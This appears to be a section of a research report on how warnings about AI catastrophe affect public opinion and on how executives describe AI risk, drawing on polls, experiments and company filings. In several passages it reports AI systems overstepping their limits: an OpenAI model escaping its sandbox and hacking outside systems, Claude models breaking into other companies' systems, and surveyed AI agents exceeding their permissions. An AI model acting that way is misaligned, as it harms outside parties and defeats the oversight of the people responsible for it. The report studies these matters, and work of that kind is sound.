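Newcomers seem to have changed their views most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them. But people rated their prior familiarity only after the event, so someone who found the talk eye-opening may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would produce the same pattern. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

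This audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than most people. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were given the same statement in 2024. An audience open to the argument may be easier to persuade than the public, but its concern also has less room to rise.

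The study also had no control group. Thinking about a question for an hour can change someone's answer, and some people may have felt they should agree with the speaker, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if upward shifts were more common than downward ones than if the two were equally common. The rise is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but this doesn't show that the arguments caused it. Ideally, someone other than the speaker would repeat the study and survey a similar audience at an unrelated talk as a control group.

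### Articles, videos and a one-sentence statement

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven news articles or videos, 50 people per item. Before they saw anything, 12% named AI unprompted as a cause of extinction, which is the Observatory's figure for that month. After reading an article in The Economist, 52% named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. The figure was 48% for each of a CNN video, a CNBC video and a Time essay by Yudkowsky, and about 30% for each of two Fox News items. Average estimates of the probability that AI would cause extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, with the largest rise after Yudkowsky's essay. Concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

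The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But with 50 people per item, the gap between 52% and 30% is only about 2.3 standard errors. Seven items allow 21 comparisons, so chance could easily produce one gap of that size. The items also differed in content, and the Fox News video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI. As in the Harvard study, nobody answered the questions twice without seeing a warning in between, so some of the rise may have occurred because participants had just been reminded of AI.

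In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, these readers saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for fear of losing control was inconclusive. The questions about testing and control were different before and after the reading, so the change in questions may explain some of the drop in confidence. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, which makes that result more reliable.

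Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described the software in human terms, for instance by referring to how models "think", and others avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. A text's argument therefore seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms, at least after one reading.

Counterarguments may matter a great deal. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, read one of several arguments, then estimated it again. One argument was that people will build highly capable AI agents with the wrong goals, which will end up controlling the future. In the survey's first round, far more people lowered their estimates than raised them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling, probably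 because each argument came with a list of counterarguments. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, calls it "small and scrappy", so this is only weak evidence. But most of the other studies presented mainly one side, while people outside experiments usually hear both.

Rethink Priorities' survey on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement was an ordinary poll in which everyone saw the same sentence, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside these experiments. It asked 2,407 Americans about the statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after it came out, and an estimated 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that, among those who disagreed, some thought other threats were more urgent, about 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9% thought AI would remain under human control.

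People could agree with the statement without being worried. In the same poll, 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, compared with 71% in April. If the statement and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation scared people that spring, the effect was too small to show up clearly in general worry about AI.

### Should campaigners talk about catastrophe?

Campaigners who want stricter rules for AI disagree about what to tell the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise against leading with extinction. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Job losses and harm to children are easier to imagine. As evidence, they note that Americans rarely searched for "AI extinction" even after the famous warnings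 of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news reports linked chatbots to suicides.

They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. With this method, researchers can score a message as

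(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores only rank the messages against each other, so the last-place message may still persuade people who hear it alone, and the first-place message may not get anyone to sign a petition. The test had no control group and didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. It is decent evidence that jobs and children make a better opening for a campaign, but weak evidence that people reject warnings about extinction.

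The experiments mostly suggest that people don't reject warnings about AI catastrophe. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study raised concern about it. Johanna, an Oxford master's student, got a similar result with longer articles in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about existential risk. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and only a third as many as in the control group called it extremely low. It also raised support for pausing AI development the most.

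Johanna's results give Trippenbach and colleagues some support too. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect. All three articles raised support for regulation. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, but the differences between the three were not significant. Readers who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it. This fits the advice in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) to move away from stories in which harm is inevitable. But the study used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone might explain the differences.

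Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. That claim looks weaker now, because unprompted mentions of AI as a cause of extinction rose sharply in 2026 and YouGov's measure of concern had nearly returned to its 2023 level by April. People could clearly still become more worried about extinction, whether or not warnings caused the increase. The paper's main claim, which was about political action, looks more accurate, since very few voters call AI the country's biggest issue.

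Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to scripts about AI. In late July, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings of catastrophe. This worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced these citations with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked outside systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed future catastrophes as fearmongering.

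Both scripts began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, as Trippenbach and colleagues would recommend, but catastrophe became believable only once there was a real example. Engagious gives no figures for the effect, and it also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. The new group may also have been easier to persuade. Still, the result makes sense if people doubt warnings about catastrophe mainly because nothing like it has happened.

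Two experiments on other subjects suggest that campaigners can make a distant danger feel personal. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story had them waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their day. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, writing one made the problem feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on policy views was 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. People who knew little about science funding moved more than people who knew a lot, much like the Harvard audience. So people may respond to a danger they know little about, but making it feel closer doesn't always change what they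 want done about it.

### Misuse messages and loss-of-control messages

No published experiment appears to directly compare a warning about misuse with a warning about loss of control. Such an experiment would need two texts of similar length, vividness and severity, for example one in which terrorists use AI to kill a million people and one in which an AI system that nobody can stop kills a million people.

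The closest public comparison of misuse and loss of control is Trippenbach and colleagues' test of messages about weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The weapons messages did better, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This fits polls in which more people choose misuse as their greater fear. But the themes also differ in how familiar and extreme they are, and existential risk can include misuse. Johanna's articles each covered both bad actors and AI getting out of control, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Hoes and Gilardi compared existential risks with a mixture of bias, misinformation and job losses, much of which isn't misuse.

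Field's survey of 111 AI experts came close in design. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages, including an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI may not do what people want and a WIRED article about a way to block malicious use. But the article offers a solution to misuse, while Russell's essay warns of a danger. With about 28 people per group, the survey could reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's much larger study probably had a far smaller effect than that.

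### How long the effects last

Nobody seems to have measured whether these changes in opinion last even a week. The Harvard audience answered again the same evening, and Hou and colleagues tested their readers in a single session. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects and recommends following people over time.

The effects could fade as people forget the article or hear replies to it, or build up because the public sees AI stories every week. The national polls from before and after the warnings of May 2023 are too far apart to settle this.

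A proper test would survey both the readers and the control group again after about a month, and it would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, researchers need about 2 × (2.8*σ*/*d*)² people in each, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers. If half of the 0.28-point effect in Hoes and Gilardi's February survey remained, and answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, the study would need about 1,150 people per group to answer a month later. Hoes and Gilardi's June survey started with about that many in each group, so such a study is feasible, but it would have to recruit more people at the start because some would drop out.

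## What executives name as AI risk

Pollsters usually ask executives about risks to their own company rather than to humanity, so it is hard to test the common claim that business people see AI risk mainly as misuse.

The claim holds up when executives are asked about cybersecurity, but when asked about AI, they mostly name operational risks, such as failed projects and lawsuits, or say they fear falling behind competitors. Few business surveys mention losing control of AI. An exception is *CIOs and AI fears*, a poll of chief information officers by the technology research company Gartner. It found that 90% were worried about losing control, but half of all respondents were only slightly worried.

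### Fourteen options, none about runaway AI

*Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities* (2026), an annual survey by North Carolina State University and the consultancy Protiviti, has one of the most detailed lists of AI risks. The 1,540 directors and senior executives surveyed around the world in September and October 2025 chose, from a list of 14 AI issues, the three most important to their organisation over the next two to three years.

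The last column of the table shows which of this report's categories each issue falls into. Falling behind has its own category because the harm comes from a competitor's use of AI rather than the company's own.

| AI issue | Share who chose it | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed for AI, and exposure to cyberattacks | 31% | Operational or misuse |
| Fitting AI into existing systems, processes and teams | 31% | Operational |
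| Preparing staff to get value from AI | 29% | Operational |
| Deploying AI too slowly to compete | 28% | Falling behind |
| Weak governance and accountability | 24% | Operational |
| Large investments with uncertain returns | 22% | Operational |
| Poor decisions caused by "AI misuse or inaccuracies" | 21% | Operational or misuse |
| Laws and regulations on AI | 20% | Operational |
| Disruption of the business model | 18% | Falling behind |
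| Building AI into products and services | 18% | Operational |
| Low morale and resistance to change | 15% | Operational |
| Effects on partner companies | 15% | Operational |
| Investors' views of the AI strategy | 15% | Operational |
| Damage to reputation from errors, bias or misuse | 13% | Operational or misuse |

The shares add up to 300% because everyone chose three issues. The purely operational issues received 189 of those 300 points, or 63% of all choices. Falling behind received 15%, and the three issues that mix operational risk with misuse received 22%. Even if everyone who chose a mixed issue was thinking of criminals, misuse would account for only about a fifth of all choices.

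The true share is probably lower, because "misuse" in business surveys often means that staff use AI badly. A manager who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer would fit "AI misuse or inaccuracies", although nobody intended any harm. The item on data and cyberattacks also mixes different risks. NC State explains that it covers both attackers who corrupt a model's training data and confidential data that leaks while a company is using AI.

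NC State concludes that executives focus on organisational and operational risks rather than existential threats. That is probably true, but this question can't show it, because no option mentions extinction or a system that people can't stop. The closest option is weak governance and accountability, which the report connects to the difficulty of overseeing more autonomous systems, but a company with weak governance may still be able to switch its AI off.

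The results also depend on respondents' jobs. Fitting AI into existing systems was a priority for 52% of chief executives but only 15% of chief information security officers, while 42% of heads of internal audit and 17% of board members chose weak governance. Only 62 of the 1,540 respondents were chief executives, compared with 314 chief financial officers and 236 chief operating officers. A survey with a different mix of jobs could easily produce a different top three.

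### AI's climb up the risk rankings

General surveys of business risk show how AI compares with dangers such as recession or war. *AI was not even in the top 20 business risks* (Jones, 2023) reports on a survey of 2,800 managers and executives by Aon, an insurance broker and consultancy. Respondents ranked AI 49th among the risks to their companies and expected it to be 17th in future. Cyberattacks and data breaches came first in both rankings.

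Aon said that participants should have ranked AI higher. It has a commercial interest in companies worrying about risk, but Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School also said he would put AI in the top five. He thought companies might do too little with AI or do it poorly, a concern that has little to do with misuse.

AI has since risen quickly in a survey by the insurer Allianz (2026). It was 11th in 2021, 14th in 2023, 12th in 2024 and 10th in 2025, then jumped to second in January 2026, behind cyber risk, with 32% of responses.

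The extinction warnings of 2023 hardly show up in these rankings. The share of Britons who picked AI as a likely cause of human extinction more than doubled between early 2022 and 2023, but businesses ranked AI no higher in Allianz's 2024 survey than in its 2022 one. AI jumped in the ranking two years later, and Allianz attributes this to more companies using AI in their main operations. The jump came before most of the rogue AI incidents of 2026, so those can't have caused it. Executives seem to worry about AI mainly once their own companies depend on it, although the timing alone doesn't prove this.

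Allianz describes the AI option with the examples of implementation challenges, liability, and misinformation or disinformation. The first two are operational risks. The third could be misuse, if someone spreads lies about a company, or an operational risk, if the company's own chatbot gives false information. Respondents who tick the option don't have to say which example they mean. Allianz says respondents pointed to three main kinds of AI risk, which it calls operational, legal and reputational. These include failed systems, biased decisions and liability for harmful results. Among 1,084 respondents, 44% thought AI brought their industry more benefits than risks, and 19% thought the opposite.

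AI briefly led the list of industry risks named by US chief executives in *US CEO Confidence*, a quarterly survey by the Conference Board (a business research group) and the Business Council (an association of chief executives). Of the 142 CEOs surveyed between 3 and 16 February 2026, 60% named AI or new technology as a top concern, up from 53% the quarter before, according to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026). AI had never led the list before, though the question had included it since 2024.

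Inc. Arabia's headline, *60 Percent Of CEOs Fear AI More Than War*, misrepresents this result. AI was one point ahead of geopolitical risk, a difference of one or two CEOs, and many respondents must have named both. Even the rise from 53% to 60% could be chance, since two random samples of this size would need to differ by about 12 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. According to the article itself, CEOs fear that competitors will overtake them if they invest too little in AI and that they will waste money if they invest too much.

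By the second quarter, nearly two thirds of the CEOs named cyber risk as a top risk, according to Albany CEO's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2* (2026). In the same survey, 56% thought AI would have only a moderate impact on their industry, so probably few of them had an AI catastrophe in mind when they ranked AI among the top risks.

Another survey, by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026), found that 60% of American CEOs named "the pace of AI innovation and risk management" as the top factor affecting their organisation's prosperity over the next three years. This figure measures something different from the earlier 60%, because CEOs who expect AI to make their company rich could also have given that answer.

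### Cybersecurity, where misuse dominates

The best evidence for the claim about misuse comes from questions that link AI to cybersecurity. Peck (2026), in *CEO confidence drops into negative territory*, reports that 94% of 131 Fortune 500 CEOs put cybersecurity threats among their top concerns about AI. The Conference Board and the Business Council surveyed them between 21 September and 5 October 2026. Their concerns about cybersecurity and about AI had both risen significantly in three months.

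KPMG's annual survey of 400 CEOs of large American companies, published the same day, had similar results. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 85% said cybercrime and weak cybersecurity would affect their organisation's prosperity over the next three years, a higher share than for inflation or geopolitics. As reasons for spending more on cybersecurity, 78% cited targeted attacks and social engineering with AI, in which criminals trick staff into giving them money or access. Malware or phishing created with AI was a reason for 76%, and data and privacy risks from the company's own AI agents were a reason for 73%.

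Malware and phishing are clearly misuse, but the question was about cybersecurity spending, and most answers to such a question will be about attacks. The same applies to KPMG's smaller survey in March, reported in Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), in which about nine in ten CEOs were concerned about AI-powered malware and phishing. These results show that CEOs take AI-assisted crime seriously, but not that they consider it the main risk of AI.

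Misuse looks less dominant when a cybersecurity survey also lists companies' own mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) asked more than 100 CEOs about the security risks of generative AI. Data leaks came first with 30% and attackers' growing capabilities second with 28%, which is practically a tie in a sample this small. A leak could be an operational mistake, such as an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot, or misuse, such as a thief extracting the contract from it. Among cyber risks overall, CEOs ranked fraud and phishing first, replacing ransomware, and weaknesses in AI systems second.

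KPMG's quarterly survey of senior leaders at large companies groups "cybersecurity and employee misuse" into a single item, which covers both accidental data leaks by employees and attacks by foreign hackers. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that 44% named this item as their most serious problem in early 2026, up from a third in late 2025.

| Survey | Answer option | Kind of risk |
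|---|---|---|
| Allianz | AI, including implementation, liability and misinformation | Mostly operational, some misuse |
| Conference Board, February 2026 | AI and new technology | Unclear |
| Peck, on the October 2026 survey | Cybersecurity threats | Mostly misuse |
| Lichtenberg, on KPMG | Social engineering and targeted attacks with AI | Misuse |
| Lichtenberg, on KPMG | AI-assisted malware or phishing | Misuse |
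| Lichtenberg, on KPMG | Data and privacy risks from AI agents | Operational or misuse |
| World Economic Forum | Data leaks through generative AI | Operational or misuse |
| World Economic Forum | Attackers' growing capabilities | Misuse |
| Cybersecurity Dive, on KPMG | Cybersecurity and employee misuse | Misuse or operational |

AI's rankings in general risk surveys probably understate how much executives fear misuse of it. Aon, Allianz and the Conference Board all list cyber risk separately from AI, so an executive who worries about AI-written phishing emails will probably tick "cyber". Only other worries, such as failed projects and lawsuits, would then count towards AI. In the NC State survey, cyber threats ranked first among 28 near-term risks and AI ranked sixth, but nobody knows how much of the fear of cyber threats is about attackers who use AI.

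"Cybersecurity threats" also became a more ambiguous answer during 2026. By the time of the October survey, Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems without anyone intending it. A CEO who had read about this might have been thinking of AI systems as well as human hackers. Most CEOs were probably still thinking of criminals, whose attacks are far more common.

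KPMG has a commercial interest in these answers. It is building cyber defence models with partner companies, and its US chief executive, Tim Walsh, told Lichtenberg that old and insecure computer systems were "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity". The answers may still be true, but this interest may explain why KPMG asks many questions about cybersecurity and hardly any about loss of control, which it can't sell much protection against.

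### What companies tell their investors

Company filings are a useful check on surveys, because a careless statement in one can have legal consequences. American public companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual report, the 10-K, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for terms related to AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

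The researchers then read the AI passages in 50 of the 2024 reports and labelled each sentence by hand. The reports came from the ten largest technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Legal risks came up most often in all three groups, followed by competitive risks. The legal risks included compliance costs, lawsuits and intellectual property disputes. The competitive risks included falling behind and having to make large investments with uncertain returns.

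Misuse came up less often. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put it in a broad group of "societal" risks that also included bias, privacy and technical failures, and the group as a whole ranked third. Cyberattacks and fraud by outsiders were among the most common themes in this group. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that attackers were using AI to become more sophisticated. The order of the groups is more reliable than their exact averages, some of which look too high for the number of sentences the researchers labelled.

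The companies in the sample barely mentioned loss of control. None disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities or from AI systems interacting with each other. The closest was a warning from Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment company, that neither it nor the businesses it invests in could fully check how AI turns inputs into outputs. Such a system might give bad advice without anyone noticing, but that would be an operational risk rather than loss of control, because people could still stop using it.

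Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues caution that many of the warnings are stock phrases that could appear in any company's report. They didn't measure how common these phrases were, and 50 companies is a small sample. But they found them in all three groups, and earlier research had found similar stock phrasing in reports about cybersecurity.

Liability rules help explain both the choice of risks and the vague language. A company that leaves out an important risk may face SEC penalties or a shareholder lawsuit, while adding a sentence about AI takes almost no effort, so lawyers have good reason to add one even if management isn't worried. A detailed admission is more dangerous, because someone harmed by a biased hiring tool could quote the company's own description of the tool's flaws in court. Companies are therefore safest when they mention many risks and give little detail about each.

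The SEC has fined companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". That may be why 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% mentioned it in the description but not as a risk. Some of the rise from 4% to 43% is therefore probably due to legal caution rather than growing fear.

The rules also leave out most harm to other people. Companies must disclose what could hurt the business or its shares, so a bank has to mention fraud against itself but not the effects of AI on democracy. Human extinction would hurt the share price, but companies have little legal reason to warn of it because no shareholders would be left to sue. The lack of warnings about losing control of AI is therefore weak evidence of what executives believe. The filings are better evidence of which AI risks company lawyers think could cost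 shareholders money.

### When someone asks about humanity

Executives sound far more alarmed when asked about the risk to humanity. In June 2023 the Yale School of Management's Chief Executive Leadership Institute polled 119 CEOs, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, at an online event about AI. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reports that 8% thought AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% in ten, while 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

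The three answers forced a CEO who thought AI might destroy humanity in 2060, or who thought it possible but extremely unlikely, to choose between "ten years" and "never", so the 42% could be too high or too low. It also doesn't measure how likely the CEOs considered extinction, because the question was about what AI could do. The 8% represents about ten people. The respondents were attendees at an AI event rather than a random sample, and the extinction statement had come out a few weeks earlier, so the idea was fresh in their minds.

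Accounts of a second question in the same poll contradict each other. Egan reports that 58% of the CEOs said the potential catastrophe of AI was not overstated. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reports that 42% said AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% said it couldn't. If Egan is right, at least 16% of the CEOs thought both that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of catastrophe was not overstated. These views are consistent, since a catastrophe can leave most people alive. Both accounts report that 42% said AI could destroy humanity, so that figure is safer to use.

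The Yale question, like most questions about extinction, doesn't separate misuse from loss of control. Gartner asked 114 chief information officers specifically how worried they were about losing control of AI systems as these become more advanced. Half were slightly worried, 40% were more worried than that, and about 10% were not worried at all.

Fewer of them seem to have been strongly concerned about extinction. When Gartner asked about AI as an existential threat, 72% had slight or moderate concern, 19% had none, and about 9% had more. Yet 67% agreed with the extinction statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and 69% expected AI to have a mostly positive influence on humanity in their lifetime. At least 36% must therefore have both agreed with the statement and been optimistic about AI.

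Gartner did not ask for a similar rating of misuse, so its poll can't show which danger worried the officers more. Several of the comments it published are about misuse, including one about "dangerous actors and corrupt governments". Another respondent feared that people would first fail to regulate AI and later be unable to control it. Gartner published too few comments for a count to mean much. The poll shows that many technology executives, when asked, say they worry about losing control of AI, even though the subject hardly appears in surveys of company risk.

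### Fearing extinction and listing lawsuits

A CEO can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still name fraud, lawsuits and slow adoption as the company's main AI risks, partly because the survey questions cover different periods. KPMG asks about the next three years and NC State about the next two to three, while the Yale poll used periods of five and ten years and Gartner asked about the respondent's lifetime. An executive who expects disaster in 2033 has no reason to mention it when asked about risks through 2029.

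The more important reason is that a company can do something about fraud. If *p*₀ is the chance of a loss *L* when the company does nothing and *p*₁ is the chance after it acts, then acting is worth (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* to the company. Suppose training staff to recognise cloned voices cuts the yearly chance of a 10 million dollar fraud from 20% to 10%. The training is then worth up to 1 million dollars a year. The CEO of a supermarket chain might put the chance of extinction at 5%, but nothing the chain does will noticeably change it, so *p*₀ − *p*₁ is close to zero.

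Extinction is so bad that a government has good reason to pay for even a tiny reduction in its probability. A company has less reason, because it can't lose more than everything it owns and its competitors would share the benefit without paying for it. The same logic can lead a CEO who worries about extinction to adopt AI faster. If one retailer refuses to use AI, the technology will develop at much the same speed, and the retailer will lose customers to those that use it. The CEO might reasonably want a law that slows everyone down while telling the board that the company is moving too slowly.

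The Yale event fits this explanation. While 42% of the CEOs said AI could destroy humanity, only 13% thought its opportunities were overstated, according to Egan. *Chief Executive* describes one CEO after another explaining how their company was already using AI, and Walmart's Doug McMillon called it "an exciting time". Some of the 42% may also have given a dramatic answer that they didn't take very seriously. To test this, a pollster would need to ask the same executives about the risks to their company and to humanity, and what they would pay or give up to reduce each.

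### AI company leaders and other technology executives

Leaders of frontier AI companies are far more likely than other executives to talk publicly about catastrophe. OpenAI's Sam Altman and senior executives from Google and Microsoft signed the extinction statement in 2023. Altman was also among the leaders who backed the September 2026 call for a slowdown.

Executives in the wider technology industry have more ordinary worries. In the NC State survey, the 167 respondents in technology, media and telecommunications most often chose preparing staff for AI (44%), fitting it into existing systems (42%), and data and cyberattacks (38%). Executives in healthcare and energy had the same top three. At the Yale event, AOL's founder Steve Case wanted rules to keep the big AI platforms open to start-ups, according to Chief Executive. The technology investor Roger McNamee was most concerned that companies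 would roll out AI without proper care. He also warned that they were racing for a monopoly and using hype to persuade people that AI was inevitable.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the largest technology companies' filings often blame outsiders, such as people who misuse their models, for the harm AI could do to society, and rarely acknowledge the companies' own part in it. Meta, which develops its own AI models, warned investors that it might not have "control over" what third parties do with AI, meaning control over people rather than over an AI system. This framing suits developers, who have less to answer for if the user is at fault.

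Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are both in the sample of 50, so even these frontier AI companies disclosed nothing about dangerous AI capabilities in their reports for 2024, although senior people at Microsoft and Google had signed the extinction statement in 2023. The signatories were giving their personal views on a risk to humanity, whereas the reports cover risks to shareholders, and companies can be sued over what they say in them. OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time and didn't have to file such reports, so their leaders' public statements can't be compared with company disclosures in the same way.

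Frontier AI leaders may talk about losing control because they see their models' behaviour first. They may also benefit from such talk, as McNamee's point about hype suggests, because saying a technology could end the world makes it sound valuable. Both reasons can apply to the same person. No survey compares these leaders with other technology executives on the same questions. Walsh, whose clients include many ordinary companies, takes a more moderate view than either the optimists or the alarmed. He told Lichtenberg that he didn't think it would take a disaster to put checks on AI, because some developers were already pacing the release of their models over safety concerns.

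## What companies mean by losing control of AI agents

Executives rarely mention loss of control when pollsters ask about company risks, but the word "control" has become common in business surveys as companies put AI agents to work. Companies usually mean something much milder by it than AI safety researchers do. A company that complains about a lack of control typically has agents that exceed their permissions, or doesn't know how many agents it has. In almost all the cases these surveys count, people could still switch the agent off.

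Companies are also letting AI do more. *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?* (Kleppe, Mills and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 10% of organisations had given AI decision-making powers, a share that respondents expected to reach 35% within three years. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may act on its own mistake, for example by sending a payment, before anyone can step in.

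### Control or understanding

Boston Consulting Group's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) reports a January survey of 2,360 executives in 16 markets. The firm, which sells advice on adopting and governing AI, asked them for the "top three risks you are most concerned about" with AI.

| Risk | Share in 2026 | Change from 2025, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and cybersecurity | 53% | −12 |
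| "Lack of control or understanding of AI decisions" | 41% | −7 |
| Regulation and compliance | 39% | −5 |
| Technological failure | 38% | +6 |
| Geopolitical instability | 17% | +10 |
| Environmental impact | 13% | +8 |

The second item combines two worries, not understanding an AI system and not being able to control it. A bank that can't explain why its software refused a loan can still stop using the software. A manufacturer has lost control if its purchasing agent keeps placing orders after staff tell it to stop, even if its engineers know exactly what went wrong. Executives with either worry choose the same item, so the 41% can't be read as the share who fear losing control.

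The year before, 48% had chosen it, according to BCG (2025). Chance alone would rarely produce a seven-point fall in samples this large, but the two surveys also sampled different groups. The 2025 survey covered 1,803 top executives in 19 markets, while the 2026 one covered fewer markets and included some executives a level below the top. Respondents were also limited to three choices, and the three falls in the table add up to 24 points, as do the three rises. An executive who worried about control as much as ever may have dropped it to make room for geopolitics.

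The fall is therefore weak evidence that executives became less worried. But there is no sign that the spread of agents had made them more worried about losing control by January 2026, before most of the incidents at AI developers became public.

BCG also asked whether agents were an opportunity or a threat for the organisation's cybersecurity, and 59% said both. Most of BCG's examples of threats involve attackers, as when agents send fraudulent messages or change security settings "if taken over". These are cases of misuse, even when the agent belongs to the company under attack.

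### Agents that break the rules

Many of the most alarming figures come from surveys paid for by companies that sell ways to manage agents. In 2026 the Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and managing AI. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 31% of all respondents, and 53% of those in the UK, had seen an agent break company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers. That wording is the article's paraphrase of the survey question, and it doesn't specify how serious the effects had to be.

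The British figure probably comes from a small group. An earlier Harris Poll survey for Dataiku had only 75 British CIOs among its 600 respondents, according to Digitalisation World's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. With 75 people, the margin of error on 53% would be about 11 points. The gap between Britain and the other countries still looks too large for chance, but it could exist without British agents behaving worse, because British companies may use more agents or their CIOs may be more willing to admit to problems.

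Companies can also only report the breaches they notice. Of the British CIOs, 68% said they would need more than 24 hours to detect a rogue agent, and only 49% could produce an audit trail of an agent's actions. A low figure in another country could mean few breaches or poor monitoring.

Journalists described these breaches in much more dramatic terms. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) had the tagline "Don't say Skynet". An agent that emails a price list to the wrong customer has broken company policy and affected the business, but that is far from a machine uprising.

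*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an even higher figure, from a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for Cequence Security. In TechInformed's fuller wording, an agent had acted "outside its intended scope or authorized access". The 65% consists of 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36%, more than half of the total, who caught the problem before it had one.

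Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* covers companies with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. Cequence sells a product that it says protects against "rogue agents". Mascellino reports that 32% of the companies could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work but still expected to regain control.

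Scope violations seem common in other surveys too. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their permissions. Zenity, which sells security for agents, financed the survey. Another 53% said their agents exceed their permissions occasionally or sometimes, according to a second Cloud Security Alliance article. Three sponsors of these surveys sell related products, so the exact percentages deserve some doubt, but it would be surprising if software with broad access and vague instructions always stayed within its limits.

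### The "control gap"

IBM (2026) uses the word "control" most prominently. Between January and April 2026, IBM, which sells AI and consulting, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies with the research firm Oxford Economics. It reported in June that two thirds were accountable for AI systems they "do not fully control", and called this an AI control gap. In the same survey, 70% said that teams in their company were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. Much of the gap is thus due to IT departments not keeping track of what their colleagues deploy, rather than to people being unable to control the AI itself.

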